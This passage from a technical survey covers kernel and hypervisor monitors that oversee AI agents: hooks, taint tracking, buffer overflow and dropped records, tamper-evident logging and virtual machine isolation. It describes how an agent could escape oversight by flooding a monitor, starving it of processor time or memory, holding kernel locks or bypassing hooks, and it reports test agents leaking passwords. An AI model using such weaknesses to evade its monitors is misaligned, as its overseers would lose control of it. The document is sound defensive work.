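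| Protected file | 14.9 s → 16.9 s | 12.9% | 0.83 s → 1.34 s | 61.5% |
| 14 listed files | 10.9 s → 12.2 s | 12.3% | 0.99 s → 1.35 s | 35.8% |

For the unprotected file, the monitor added less time on the physical machine (about 0.5 s) than on the virtual one (1.8 s). The percentages are higher on the physical machine because it did the underlying work about 18 times as fast.

In a separate measurement, one million cycles of opening, reading and closing an unprotected file took 765 ms without the monitor and 1,020 ms with a full contract, or about a quarter of a microsecond more per cycle. The monitor also slows programs that have nothing to do with the agent, because the kernel calls the hooks for every process on the machine. With the eBPF programs loaded but no contract on the process, the same million cycles took 872 ms, 14% more than without them.

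Ordinary work involves far fewer file operations per second, so ActPlane slows it much less. On the file workloads above, Cui and colleagues measured an overhead of 33–61% for ActPlane in the virtual machine and 137–179% on the physical one. With 32 rules loaded, Zheng and colleagues measured 1.9% for replaying an agent's recorded tool actions and 6.5% for compiling the Linux kernel. Opening a file took 0.58 µs without ActPlane, 6.9 µs with 32 rules and 13.4 µs with 100, so the relative overhead for a single operation is very high. But a language model takes 2–10 s to reply, and monitoring a few thousand file operations adds only milliseconds to that. A developer is more likely to notice the monitor during a large compilation or a search through a whole disk.

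### Following child processes and files

The monitor's rules also have to cover every program that the agent starts. Whenever a process creates another, Linux reaches a tracepoint before the new one runs, and a monitor in the kernel can run code there that copies the parent's marks to the child. A monitor in user mode that checks the process list every second can miss a script that starts and finishes between checks.

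If the marks are stored in a table indexed by process number, the monitor can wrongly attribute an unrelated program to the agent, because Linux reuses the numbers of processes that have ended. ContractWarden instead attaches its marks to the kernel's own record of each process, and they disappear with that record. It also keeps the agent's processes in a control group and removes the task's rules only when the group is empty, since a background job may outlive the program that started it.

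Tracking which process started which is not enough when data passes through a file. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related system that records such connections but does not block anything. In the test, an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file, and another command renamed it. A program on the same machine that the agent had not started then read the file. An application-level tool that logged the agent's own steps had no record of this read. Agent-Warden linked all the steps because its marks passed from the writing process to the file, and then to the program that read it. It did so in all 30 runs for each of two versions, on both an x86 and an Arm machine. In one case, the program that the agent had not started tried to read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended.

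Agent-Warden's hook updates the marks and writes a short record into a buffer while the calling thread waits. A collector later assembles the records into a graph of who wrote and read what. The system added 0.2–3.5% to running time in a workload of process launches and file operations. The lowest figure, 0.2% on the x86 machine, had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, so it is indistinguishable from zero. Building the graph later keeps the delay short, but the analysis comes after the action, and the collector can fall behind when events arrive too quickly.

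The two systems from this group treat child processes differently. When a child process ends, Agent-Warden connects the parent to everything the child had touched, even if the parent never used the result. ContractWarden deliberately does not pass a child's restriction up to the parent. A false connection in a record wastes some of an investigator's time, but in ContractWarden it would cut off a working program's network access.

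Marks on files can also get lost. Agent-Warden keeps them with the in-memory inode, which the kernel may discard when memory runs short, and they do not survive a restart. ContractWarden uses the same kind of storage for marks that spread from one file to another, so it may lose them too.

### Rules about a sequence of actions

ActPlane uses similar tracking to enforce the instructions that developers write for coding agents. Zheng and colleagues collected these instructions from 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 rules. By their classification, a kernel hook can check 29% of the rules, such as a ban on changing certain files, from a single event. Another 16%, such as "run the tests before committing", depend on what happened earlier. ActPlane doesn't cover the rest, which concern the contents of files (38% of all rules) or only the agent's reasoning or style (17%).

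For the rule about tests, the kernel code records when a source file changes, when the test command runs, and whether that command exits with a success code. If the agent starts the commit command without a successful test since the last change, ActPlane kills it.

ActPlane uses a language model to translate "the tests" into the command that the project uses. To keep an agent from loosening its own restrictions, a privileged process loads the main rules before the agent starts. The agent may add stricter rules for itself and its child processes, but it cannot remove or weaken the ones it inherits. Zheng and colleagues count only the in-kernel code, about 1,800 lines, and these main rules as the trusted part of their system. That seems too narrow, because a fault in the user-mode compiler that processes the main rules could weaken them before they reach the kernel, and the in-kernel code also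 depends on the rest of Linux.

In a test on 190 recorded sessions, 114 of which broke a rule, ActPlane detected 77% of the violations. Three systems that check only the agent's tool calls detected 34–40%, and almost none of those where the forbidden action was hidden in a harmless-looking file. Most of ActPlane's misses came from rules that the language model had translated too narrowly. After one revision, detection rose to 95%, but the model had seen evidence from the missed sessions before the researchers ran them again. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 sessions that followed the rules.

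In the same test, when ActPlane returned only an error code from the kernel, such as −EPERM, which does not identify the broken rule, the agent corrected its behaviour in 31% of the detected cases. This rose to 98% when a user-mode component added an explanation, such as an instruction to run the tests first. The explanation barely affected detection, so it matters less for preventing harm than for letting the agent finish its work.

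ActPlane did about as well in a test closer to the job of a safety monitor. An unmonitored agent was given 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that called for something harmful, such as leaking passwords, and did the harmful thing in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these. In the other 28, the harm lay in a chat message, the contents of a file, or a separate service whose operations the hooks did not cover. The rules also triggered on 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without the monitor.

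### When the monitor crashes the machine

If an ordinary program uses an invalid memory address, the kernel ends that program and the others keep running. If kernel code does so, the kernel's own data may be corrupted, so the kernel often halts the whole machine to avoid further damage. A faulty monitor in user mode leaves the agent unwatched, but one in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

This happened on a very large scale in July 2024. CrowdStrike's security product Falcon ran a driver (the Windows counterpart of a kernel module) in the Windows kernel. According to ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11*, an update to the data that Falcon used to recognize malware triggered an error in this driver, and the affected computers crashed and restarted repeatedly. Microsoft estimated at the time that the update had hit 8.5 million devices. OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike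 afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026) reports that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but that many of the affected machines belonged to companies that run critical services.

Microsoft brought the main security vendors together that September to find an alternative to running their code in the kernel. In June 2025, it announced that a private preview of a new platform would begin the following month. The partners include CrowdStrike itself, Bitdefender, ESET and SentinelOne (Redmond Channel Partner, 2025). On 17 November 2026, Microsoft announced that the Windows endpoint security platform was generally available on Windows 11 (*What's next*, 2026).

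In this platform, Microsoft's own kernel code intercepts an operation and notifies the security product, which runs in user mode. The product applies its rules and can ask Windows to block the operation where the platform supports it. According to ilSoftware.it, the first version covers files, processes, the Registry (the Windows database of settings) and the Object Manager, which keeps track of system resources. This list does not include network connections, so a monitor that has to stop an agent from sending data out would still need another mechanism.

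If a product on this platform crashes, Windows can keep running, and it has a recovery mechanism for products or rules that cause trouble at startup. But a product can still hang, slow the computer down or apply the wrong rules, according to ilSoftware.it. The part that makes the decision also once again needs its own processor time, unlike a hook. The change will take a while. Microsoft has published a schedule for eight vendors and says it aims to reduce reliance on kernel-mode components, which falls short of removing them.

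Linux developers can answer the same objection differently, by keeping the decision in the kernel and restricting the code that makes it. Before an eBPF program loads, the kernel's verifier analyses it. As Cui and colleagues explain in the Agent-Warden paper, the verifier rejects a program unless it can establish that its control flow is bounded, that it accesses only valid memory, and that it calls kernel functions with the right types of data. The analysis must hold for any value the program may later read from its changeable rule tables. New data should therefore not be able to make a running eBPF program access invalid memory, as it did with the Falcon driver.

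The verifier is itself kernel code and can contain errors, and Cui and colleagues say that these mechanisms are not an absolute security boundary. The restrictions also limit what a program can do, so long or complicated analysis has to run in a user-mode collector, either after the action or while the action waits.

The verifier also cannot check whether the monitor's rules are right. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* warns that the meaning of a program's return value depends on how the program is attached. Returning 0 allows an operation when the program covers the whole system, but refuses it when the program is attached to a single control group, where 1 allows it. A program that always returns 0 at the hook for creating network sockets would therefore permit every socket in the first case and block every socket in the second, without making an invalid memory access. Developers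 have to find such errors by testing before release. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) blamed the 2024 crash on an update that CrowdStrike had not tested properly.

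## What happens when events arrive faster than the monitor can process them

Many kernel monitors only record events in the kernel and leave the analysis to a collector in user mode. The records are held in a memory buffer of limited size until the collector reads them. The collector can fall behind the agent, but the kernel code cannot, because it runs on the agent's own threads.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this type for AI agents. Its eBPF programs copy the messages between agent and model while they are unencrypted. They number each exchange and attach that number to the processes, files and sockets the agent then uses. The messages go into a 64 MiB buffer and the other records into a second one. User-mode programs reassemble the messages, group the records by number, and pass them to a language model that checks for dangerous behaviour. AgentLoupe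 added 4.5–8.0% to the completion time of three ordinary coding tasks, but these lasted no more than three minutes, so the results are little evidence of how it performs under overload.

### How long a buffer lasts

Suppose that *a* records arrive per second, the collector processes *p* per second, and the buffer has room for *N*. If *a* is greater than *p*, the backlog grows by *a* − *p* records every second, which gives two formulas:

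time until the buffer is full = N / (a − p)

share of records lost from then on = 1 − p / a

If events arrive at 1,000,000 per second and the monitor processes 200,000 per second, a buffer that holds 65,536 records fills in about 0.08 seconds (65,536 / 800,000). After that, the monitor loses 80% of the records. A buffer ten times as large takes about 0.8 seconds to fill, but the monitor then loses the same 80%, because the fraction lost depends only on the arrival and processing rates.

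A larger buffer helps with short bursts, but it also lets the collector fall further behind. A full buffer in this example holds 65,536 / 200,000 ≈ 0.33 seconds of work, so the collector reaches the newest record that long after the event. With the larger buffer, the delay is 3.3 seconds.

In practice, *p* also falls as *a* rises, unless the collector has a reserved share of processor time.

When full, some buffers discard new records and others overwrite the oldest. *WOOTdroid* (2026), a paper on monitoring Android phones, points out that tools based on ftrace, Linux's built-in tracer, overwrite old entries without warning. One missing record of a network connection can break the link between a suspicious download and the place it led to.

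### Dropping records or slowing the machine

*Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examines what an attacker could gain from such an overload. Its threat model assumes that the kernel code, the stored records and their transmission are secure, and that the attacker has no administrator rights. The attacker can only make one process, called a "super producer", generate a very large number of events. An AI agent could start a super producer by accident, for example by compiling a large project or searching a whole disk.

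A collector with a fixed amount of processor time has to drop records when events arrive faster than it can process them. If the designer instead lets it take as much time as it needs, it slows down every other program.

Three widely used tools, Sysdig, LTTng and Linux Audit, each use only one collector thread. Jiang and colleagues tested these tools and their own system, NODROP, by running one busy process per processor core for 30 seconds and counting the records that each dropped.

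| Tool | Records lost, 1 core | Records lost, 32 cores | Same, with the largest possible buffers | Trials in which an intrusion left no record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | 31% | 98.5% | 86.1% | 115 of 120 |
| LTTng | 0% | 71.9% | 49.5% | 107 of 120 |
| Linux Audit | nearly all | nearly all | 99.6% | 120 of 120 |
| NODROP | 0% | 0% | – | 0 of 120 |

These percentages are for virtual machines, and the results on physical machines were similar. The paper's introduction says that Sysdig dropped "up to 90%" of the data, but the highest figure in its detailed results is 98.9%.

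More cores made the loss worse because the load grew with the number of cores while the collector remained a single thread. The second formula gives a rough check. Sysdig processed 69% of the records on one core, so with 32 times the load and a collector no faster, it would process 69% / 32 ≈ 2% and lose about 98%.

Larger buffers helped only a little, as the formula predicts. For Sysdig and LTTng, the largest size that did not crash the machine was 768 MB per core. Enlarging Sysdig's buffer from 8 MB to that size also reduced the test programs' maximum event rate by 35%.

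The last column comes from a more realistic test on a web server with two applications. The researchers used one application to overload the monitor, then checked whether the monitor had recorded anything about an intrusion into the other. Each application had its own control group with a limit on processor time, but this barely helped because the busy application stayed within its limit and the records from both went to the same collector.

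Jiang and colleagues tested the other option by building two versions of Sysdig that keep every record. One has a collector thread for each core, and the other pauses a process when the buffer is full. Designs of this kind slowed three common server applications by up to 59.1% on average. On the web server with control groups, the second application lost up to 55.6% of its performance with the thread-per-core version and up to 83.7% with the pausing version. It lost up to 40.1% even with standard Sysdig. The kernel attributes the collector's processor time to the collector, so a limit on the busy application does not limit the collection work that application causes.

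### Charging each thread for its own records

NODROP removes the central collector. Each thread spends its own processor time on its own records:

1. The thread makes a system call. The kernel carries it out, and NODROP's kernel module writes a record to a buffer that belongs to this thread alone.
2. If the buffer still has room, the thread continues with its program.
3. If the buffer is full, or the thread is about to exit, the kernel module passes control to the "consumer", a piece of analysis code that it has placed in the process's own memory.
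4. The consumer processes the records and hands the thread back to the program.

A thread cannot get ahead of its consumer, because the program pauses while the consumer runs. A process that generates millions of events mainly slows itself, and its control group's limits apply to the extra work. NODROP slowed the three server applications by 4.0% on average, however heavy the load from the super producer. Across a wider set of applications and eight hardware configurations, its overhead was 6.58% compared with Linux without monitoring, and 6.30% lower than Sysdig's. On a 32-core virtual machine with no super producer, a benchmark that handles many small files ran 19.1% slower with NODROP and 8.6% slower with Sysdig, which could use an idle core.

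For an AI agent, the consumer's position is a concern because it puts part of the monitor back inside the controlled process. Jiang and colleagues protect the consumer with a random address, a separate stack and heap, and a processor feature that blocks access to its memory while the program's own code runs. The consumer also has more rights than the program, since it may have to write to files or the network from inside a sandbox. A flaw in the consumer could give the agent those rights.

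NODROP also records a system call only after the kernel has carried it out, then holds the record until the buffer is full or the thread ends. A thread that makes few system calls could delete a file long before the consumer analyses the record, so the record, though complete, may come too late to stop anything.

### Cheaper records and separate processors

Later systems keep a collector but reduce its workload. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich first measured existing tools on a single-threaded file benchmark. Two research systems, CamFlow and ProvBPF, lost about 66% and 98% of the file events examined. Linux Audit lost none but slowed the benchmark about eightfold. This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues' finding that Linux Audit lost nearly everything. The configuration may explain the difference, because when its queue is full, Linux Audit can either make programs wait or discard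 records.

eAudit's records take up about a tenth of the space of those from other systems. They pass through two levels of buffers, which reduces contention, and the most important events can go to storage first. In the researchers' tests, eAudit lost no data under loads that made the best earlier systems lose over 90%, and its overhead was 4.5% on the benchmarks used for the comparison. Priorities suit a safety monitor well, since a new network connection usually matters more than another read from the same source file.

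*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) later tested eAudit independently. eAudit again lost no events, with an overhead of 5.9% on network traffic and 12% on file operations. Four other tools lost 90–100% of the events in most workloads. Those four build a graph of which process used which file or connection. eAudit produces only a list of events, so anyone who wants the graph has to build it afterwards.

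The same researchers compared ways of recording only one container. In a test that started many processes, attaching the eBPF program directly to the container's control group added 0.45% overhead, checking the group inside the program added 0.85%, and recording everything and sorting it in user mode added 1.66%. The first method keeps other programs from filling the agent's buffer, but a flood of events from the agent can still fill it.

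Records waiting in memory are also easier to tamper with. According to *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022), existing systems protect their logs in batches, for example after tens of seconds, because securing each record immediately would slow the machine too much. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a method with less overhead. An eBPF program signs each record immediately, using a separate key for each core, and then replaces the key. An intruder who later gains administrator rights can still delete or change old records, but can't produce matching signatures. Nitro lost almost no records in tests where other systems lost 31–98%.

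Some newer systems run the monitor on a network card with its own processor, so programs on the host cannot take processor time from the monitor. *BlueGuard* inspects the memory of the host and its virtual machines from such a card, and can watch tens of them at once without slowing the host. Argus, a service described in NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v3.0.0*, also reads the host's memory from the card, and reports new processes, certain suspicious connections and the fingerprints of running programs. Because both systems inspect memory instead of receiving a record of every system call, they have no queue of records to overflow, but they may miss a program that starts and finishes between two inspections.

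A network card can also block actions. *SADRA* (2026) is an access control system for data centres where machines use memory and other resources over a network. The card checks every remote request, with a maximum delay that does not depend on how busy the host is. The card can block only what passes through it, so it could stop an upload to another machine but not the deletion of a file on a local disk.

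### Refusing at once and logging later

A monitor can avoid much of the problem by checking actions synchronously and logging them asynchronously. An LSM hook allows or refuses each action before it proceeds, and a record of the decision goes into a separate buffer for the collector to read later. ContractWarden, for example, works this way. If the buffer overflows, investigators lose information, but the hook still refuses forbidden actions.

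This works only if everything the hook needs is in the kernel. A rule such as "no network access after reading customer data" depends on an earlier event. If the collector tracks those events and sends its results back to the kernel, a late or missing record can cause the hook to allow a connection it should have refused. ActPlane and ContractWarden avoid this by keeping their marks in the kernel.

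A synchronous check delays every action it covers. Suppose a compilation opens two million files, one after another. At ContractWarden's quarter of a microsecond per file, the checks take half a second. At 5 ms each, they take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. In a practical design, the hook handles almost every case with a table lookup and sends only the doubtful ones to a slower program. If 200 of the two million files need the 5 ms check, those checks add one second to the compilation.

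The slower program may fail to answer, so the designer has to decide in advance what happens then. Failing closed, which means blocking the action, is safer for irreversible actions such as sending data to another machine or deleting the only copy of a file. For reading an ordinary source file, it may be enough to let the action proceed and mark the gap in the log. A monitor that blocked the agent after every lost record would interrupt each large compilation, and its users might switch it off. Sekar and colleagues expect operators to switch off logging even if it only slows the machine at busy times, which would give attackers a good moment to act.

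Pausing the agent is less drastic. When the buffer is nearly full, the monitor can freeze the agent's control group until the collector catches up. In the earlier example, a buffer that is three-quarters full has room for another 16,384 records, which arrive in about 20 ms, so the freeze has to take effect within that time. The collector then needs about a quarter of a second to process the backlog. The agent should have its own buffer. If other programs share it, they can fill it and cause the agent to be frozen, or they can end up waiting themselves.

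The monitor also has to record when it loses events, because an unmarked gap looks the same as a period in which the agent did nothing. AgentLoupe marks incomplete messages and records how many bytes are missing. A count of lost records lets a supervisor pause the agent or warn a person when the count rises.

### Waiting for kernel locks

Even a check that runs entirely in the kernel can be slow to finish, because it may have to wait for a lock. The kernel protects many shared data structures with locks, which let only one thread use a structure at a time. Control groups divide up processor time and memory, but they don't limit how long a thread can hold a lock.

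Patel, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Using Trātr to tame Adversarial Synchronization*, showed that an unprivileged program in one container could enlarge certain structures in the Linux kernel, making them much slower to search. Applications in other containers on the same machine then waited longer for the locks on those structures, and their throughput fell to between a third and a twelfth of normal. In some cases the slowdown continued after the program had stopped, because the structures remained enlarged.

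The remedy, a kernel extension called Trātr, tracks how much each user adds to these structures. When it detects an attack, it blocks the user responsible and repairs the structure. In the tests, it detected attacks in seconds, and the tracking reduced performance by 0–5%.

A synchronous check that is waiting for a lock lets nothing through. The collector and the supervisor are more exposed because they make their own system calls and can get stuck waiting for a lock while the agent continues with work that does not need it. A late heartbeat may then stop the agent even though the monitor is intact. Reserved processor time does not prevent this, since a thread waiting for a lock cannot use it. Running the agent in a virtual machine removes this particular contention because the guest kernel has its own locks.

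## Placing the monitor in the hypervisor

A monitor in the kernel is safe only while the agent has no kernel-level rights, and Cui and colleagues explicitly assume this for Agent-Warden. But some legitimate tasks, such as loading a driver, need administrator rights. An operator can grant these rights inside a virtual machine, where the agent has its own guest kernel. The monitor runs outside the guest, so even full control of the guest kernel does not give the agent access to the monitor.

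Many hosted agents already run in virtual machines. According to *Tide* (2026), a paper on the memory that such agents use, platforms such as Amazon's AgentCore and E2B put each agent in its own microVM, a virtual machine with few devices that starts in a fraction of a second. They use microVMs because one physical machine serves many customers, and containers share a kernel, which makes them too weak a boundary between customers. The microVM holds the harness, the agent's files and the tools it starts, while the model runs elsewhere. A reference design in NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* moves agents from employees' devices to a separate virtual machine for each user.

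### Nested page tables

A guest's addresses go through two translations. The first uses the guest kernel's page tables to produce guest-physical addresses, which refer to the memory that the virtual machine appears to have. The second uses the hypervisor's tables to produce host-physical addresses, the real locations in the machine's memory. Manufacturers call the hypervisor's tables Extended Page Tables on x86 and Stage 2 page tables on Arm, according to *Protection strategies*, QNX's documentation for its commercial hypervisor.

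Suppose a guest has 4 GB of memory, or about a million pages, and the monitor's rules are in host page 7,000,000. When a guest program reads its virtual page 20, the guest's page table translates this to guest page 512, and the hypervisor's table translates 512 to host page 3,200,512. An agent that controls the guest kernel can replace 512 with any number, including 7,000,000. But the hypervisor's table has entries only for the guest's own million pages, and none of them maps to the monitor's memory.

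Both sets of tables also contain permissions, and an access has to satisfy both. If the hypervisor marks a guest page as read-only, the guest kernel cannot write to it, whatever its own tables allow.

The extra lookup takes time. On an x86 processor with four levels in each set of tables, one translation can need up to 24 memory reads instead of four, because the processor must also translate the address of every guest table it reads. The processor caches recent translations, so most accesses skip these reads.

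Page tables do not restrict devices that write to memory directly. If a guest controls a real network card, a separate unit (the SMMU on Arm, the IOMMU on x86) has to confine the card to that guest's memory. QNX's hypervisor uses this unit to block and record any attempt by a device to access memory outside its guest's.

### VM exits and timers

Most of a guest's instructions run directly on the processor at full speed. The hypervisor takes over only at a VM exit. Typical causes are:

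- a memory access that the hypervisor's tables do not allow
- the use of a virtual device, such as a disk
- a change to a control register that the hypervisor has chosen to intercept
- a hypercall, which is a deliberate request from the guest
- an interrupt from the hardware, including the timer.

An ordinary system call does not cause a VM exit. When the agent opens a file, the processor switches from user mode to kernel mode inside the guest, and the guest kernel handles the call. The hypervisor receives a request only if the file is not already in the guest's memory and the guest kernel has to read it from the virtual disk.

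The timer prevents the guest from keeping the processor indefinitely. The hypervisor sets it before running the guest, and when it fires, control returns to the hypervisor. This happens even if the guest kernel has switched interrupts off, because that setting affects only the interrupts the hypervisor passes to the guest. A guest kernel in an endless loop therefore loses the processor, just as an ordinary program would.

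| Action by an agent that controls the guest kernel | Result |
|---|---|
| Kill every process | Only the guest's processes end; the monitor has no process ID in the guest |
| Overwrite all memory it can address | The guest crashes; the monitor's memory stays intact |
| Change the scheduler or switch off interrupts | The guest rearranges only the processor time that the hypervisor gives it |
| Delete every file | The guest's files are gone; the monitor's program and rules are outside |

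The hypervisor can pause the guest, read its memory, save its complete state, restart it or end it. Pausing stops all the virtual processors, and with them every program the agent has started in the guest, so the monitor doesn't need to track which process started which.

### Reading the guest's memory from outside

Garfinkel and Rosenblum named this method in their 2003 paper, *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*. An intrusion detector on the monitored machine could observe it well but was easy to attack. Moving the detector to the network made it harder to attack but limited what it could observe. A detector outside a virtual machine could observe the machine well and still be hard to attack. It would rely on the hypervisor's isolation from the guest, its ability to inspect all the guest's memory, registers and devices, and its ability to step in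 at certain events (interposition).

The prototype, Livewire, used a modified version of VMware Workstation. The hypervisor supplied the guest's memory as a long sequence of bytes. A library based on `crash`, a tool for examining failed Linux kernels, used debugging information about the guest's kernel to find its records in those bytes. Short Python modules could then retrieve, for example, a list of running processes. This translation bridges the semantic gap, but it can produce wrong results if an intruder alters the guest kernel's records.

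Four of Livewire's six modules checked the guest at intervals. One compared the process list in memory with the list that the guest's own tools reported; a difference suggested that someone was hiding a process. Another fingerprinted the in-memory code of long-running programs to detect changes made through ptrace. The other two modules responded to attempts to change the kernel's code and other sensitive memory, or to reconfigure the network card. Each attempt suspended the guest until the module replied.

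Garfinkel and Rosenblum found that reading the guest's state usually doesn't slow the guest, but that intercepting frequent events such as interrupts and memory accesses can slow it significantly. Livewire therefore intercepted only events that would definitely mean misuse.

Later systems also use introspection to block actions. *A High-performance Real-time Container File Monitoring Approach Based on Virtual Machine Introspection* (2025) describes a system that monitors files in containers from a separate virtual machine. The system keeps the guest's cached copies of the protected files in a separate memory area, captures every operation on that area, and can refuse an access in real time.

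Introspection fails if the hypervisor cannot read the guest. In a confidential virtual machine, the hardware blocks this access to protect customers who do not trust the cloud provider. *RealmEye* (2026), which addresses the problem on Arm processors, explains that earlier methods of introspection from the hypervisor do not work on confidential machines. An earlier system, 00SEVen, put the inspecting program inside the confidential machine, at one of several privilege levels that AMD's processors provide within a single guest.

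### A protected hook inside the guest

A hook in the guest kernel can read the file name and the calling process directly, while a monitor outside the guest has to reconstruct them. But an intruder in the guest kernel could remove the hook, so the hypervisor has to protect it.

*Lares* (Payne, Carbone and colleagues, 2008) placed hooks in a Windows XP guest on the Xen hypervisor and ran the security program in a second virtual machine. At each hook, control passed from the guest to the hypervisor, then to the second machine, and returned the same way. Each hook call took at least 28 µs, which is acceptable when starting a program but far too slow to run on every system call.

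The year after, Sharif, Lee and colleagues, in *Secure In-VM Monitoring Using Hardware Virtualization*, moved the monitor itself back into the guest. The hypervisor gives it a separate address space, with its own page table that the guest cannot reach. A check works like this:

1. The guest kernel reaches a hook and jumps to an entry gate, a short piece of code that the guest can run but not change.
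2. The gate switches to the monitor's page table. Only now do the monitor's code and data have addresses.
3. The monitor confirms that the call came from the right hook.
4. It examines the event and can read the guest kernel's data directly. The guest kernel's code is not executable in this address space, so it cannot run with access to the monitor's memory.
5. An exit gate switches back to the guest's page table and returns control to the kernel.

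None of these steps normally needs a VM exit. The hypervisor steps in when the guest tries to tamper with the arrangement.

| Measurement | No protection | Protected, inside the guest | In a second virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling an empty check | – | 0.469 µs | 5.055 µs |
| Checking the start of a program | 3.49 µs | 3.97 µs | 28.0 µs |
| Recording all system calls, average slowdown | – | 4.15% | 46.10% |
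| The same during text editing, the worst case | – | 9.64% | 128.84% |

For a program that makes 100,000 system calls per second, empty checks would add about 0.05 s to each second of work with the protected monitor and 0.5 s with the monitor in a separate machine. The processors are from 2009, so the tenfold difference is more informative than the times. The monitor that recorded system calls did no real analysis, and analysis would slow both designs further.

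The prototype could not safely access kernel memory that the guest had moved to disk. Only the guest kernel, which the monitor could not trust, could bring that memory back, so the monitor skipped the access.

A hook also catches only the code that reaches it. An agent that can run its own code in the guest kernel may be able to do the same work without calling the hooked function, even though the hook and the monitor are intact.

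### Protecting the guest kernel's code

The hypervisor can close this gap by keeping unapproved code from running in the guest's kernel mode. In the hypervisor's own page tables, it makes the kernel's code read-only and removes permission to execute anything else in kernel mode. Ordinary programs still have to run, so the processor must support separate execute permissions for user and kernel mode, which Intel calls mode-based execution control. This method adds little work to normal operation, because the processor consults the hypervisor's tables anyway.

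Windows does this as part of virtualization-based security. *Hybrid KVM/Hyper-V guest* (Salaün, 2025) describes the underlying mechanism, Microsoft Hyper-V's Virtual Secure Mode. This mode restricts one virtual machine (VTL0) with the help of a second (VTL1). The normal Windows kernel runs in VTL0, and a much smaller secure kernel runs in VTL1. An intruder with full control of the normal kernel cannot read or change the secure kernel's memory.

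Heki is a set of changes that Linux developers have proposed to KVM, the hypervisor in the Linux kernel. It lets a guest kernel request restrictions on its own memory, which the hypervisor then enforces. Salaün (2023), in *Hypervisor-Enforced Kernel Integrity*, explained that the permissions are then locked, with "no way back". Locking helps against an attacker, but it causes problems when the machine restarts, hibernates, or switches to a new kernel without restarting, and the May 2024 version did not yet handle these cases. Christopherson (2024), in the *Hypervisor-Enforced Kernel Integrity* discussion, told the developers not to expect much feedback until it did.

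The other project, Linux Virtualization Based Security (LVBS), comes from Microsoft and follows the Windows model, with a secure kernel in VTL1. LVBS locks important control registers, restricts access to memory, and authenticates kernel modules before they load, according to SCaLE's *Linux Virtualization Based Security (LVBS)* (2025), a conference talk announcement. A common layer is meant to make it work with different hypervisors. The Hyper-V implementation was more advanced than the KVM one. In September 2025, Salaün still described KVM as "gaining" support for Virtual Secure Mode, and Gopinath's *Linux Virtualization Based Security* (2025) also presented the KVM work as ongoing.

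These projects could protect a monitor that runs in the guest kernel. *Protecting the Protector* (Gopinath and Morris, 2025) examines how LVBS could add a layer of protection to the Linux Security Modules framework, which provides the hooks that ContractWarden uses. Ordinary checks would stay as fast as before because they would not need a VM exit.

Some kernel features legitimately change the kernel's code while it runs. *Supporting Kernel Memory Integrity Through LVBS* (Gopinath and Adeyemi, 2025) proposes ways to verify these changes even when the kernel is compromised. An eBPF monitor would need similar verification, because Linux normally translates eBPF programs into machine code when it loads them. The hypervisor has to protect the monitor's rules separately, because they are data rather than code.

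Stoppa (2026), in *NVIDIA Linux For Safety*, gives a different reason for keeping the monitor in the kernel. In systems such as cars, a monitor outside the kernel is protected from the kernel's faults, but it responds more slowly and misses failures in the fastest parts of the kernel. His demonstrator gives kernel threads different memory maps. Threads in the ordinary map can only read protected data, while threads in a protected map can also write to it. Stoppa is concerned with accidental corruption, whereas LVBS is designed to defend against an attacker.

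### On KVM, the monitor is often a host process

With KVM, the host is a complete Linux system and the monitor is often one process on it, although diagrams of privilege levels can suggest that a hypervisor-level monitor runs alone beneath the guest, in "ring −1". Each virtual machine is also a process on the host, running a program such as QEMU, Firecracker or Cloud Hypervisor that supplies the virtual devices. Each virtual processor is a thread of that process. Livewire had a similar arrangement on VMware, with the hypervisor, the library and the Python modules in separate Linux processes.

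The host can kill or delay the monitor, so the monitor needs the same protection there as any other user-mode monitor. The agent has no account on the host, so it cannot send the monitor a signal, but it can still use up resources.

Running the agent in a virtual machine also makes it harder for the agent to get the monitor killed by using up memory. In the earlier example, the out-of-memory killer killed a monitor with a 6 GB classifier rather than any of the 40 smaller test processes, which used 10 GB in total. If the tests run in a virtual machine, the host normally counts all their memory as part of one process of at least 10 GB. That process now has the highest score, so the host kills it, and the agent inside it, instead of the monitor.

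Processor time works in a similar way. The host schedules only the guest's virtual processors and a few threads that handle the guest's devices, however many threads the agent starts. The following figures assume equal weights and leave out the device threads.

| Load on one host core | Monitor's share | Time for a 5 ms check |
|---|---|---|
| 99 busy threads, no virtual machine | 1% | 500 ms |
| 99 busy threads in a guest with one virtual processor | 50% | 10 ms |
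| Ten such guests | 9% | 55 ms |

A monitor for a single guest benefits a lot from moving into the hypervisor, but on a crowded server, other customers' guests can delay it almost as much as the agent could before the move.

If the monitor process dies, KVM does not automatically pause the guest. A supervisor on the host has to pause it, or the monitor has to supply something the guest cannot work without, such as its network connection.

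### Reserved processor time

Hypervisors for vehicles and aircraft often guarantee each part of the system a certain amount of processor time. They do this in different ways.

QNX's hypervisor uses the time partitions of its small real-time kernel to separate the guests from one another and from the host. An operator could put the monitor in a host partition whose processor time no guest can use up. The assignment of memory and devices is fixed at startup, so a compromised program cannot change it. As with KVM, each virtual machine is a process on the host. QNX's *Design Safe States* explains that if a fault affects only one virtual machine, the hypervisor ends that process and everything else continues. If the fault may have spread further, the whole system shuts down and usually restarts, which stops the agent but also interrupts the monitor.

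The avionics standard ARINC 653 is stricter and gives each partition fixed slots in a repeating timetable. Xen has a scheduler of this type. A slot of 5 ms in every 50 ms gives the monitor the same time limit as the deadline reservation in the earlier example. However, if the monitor has nothing to check, its slot goes unused and the machine loses a tenth of that core's time.

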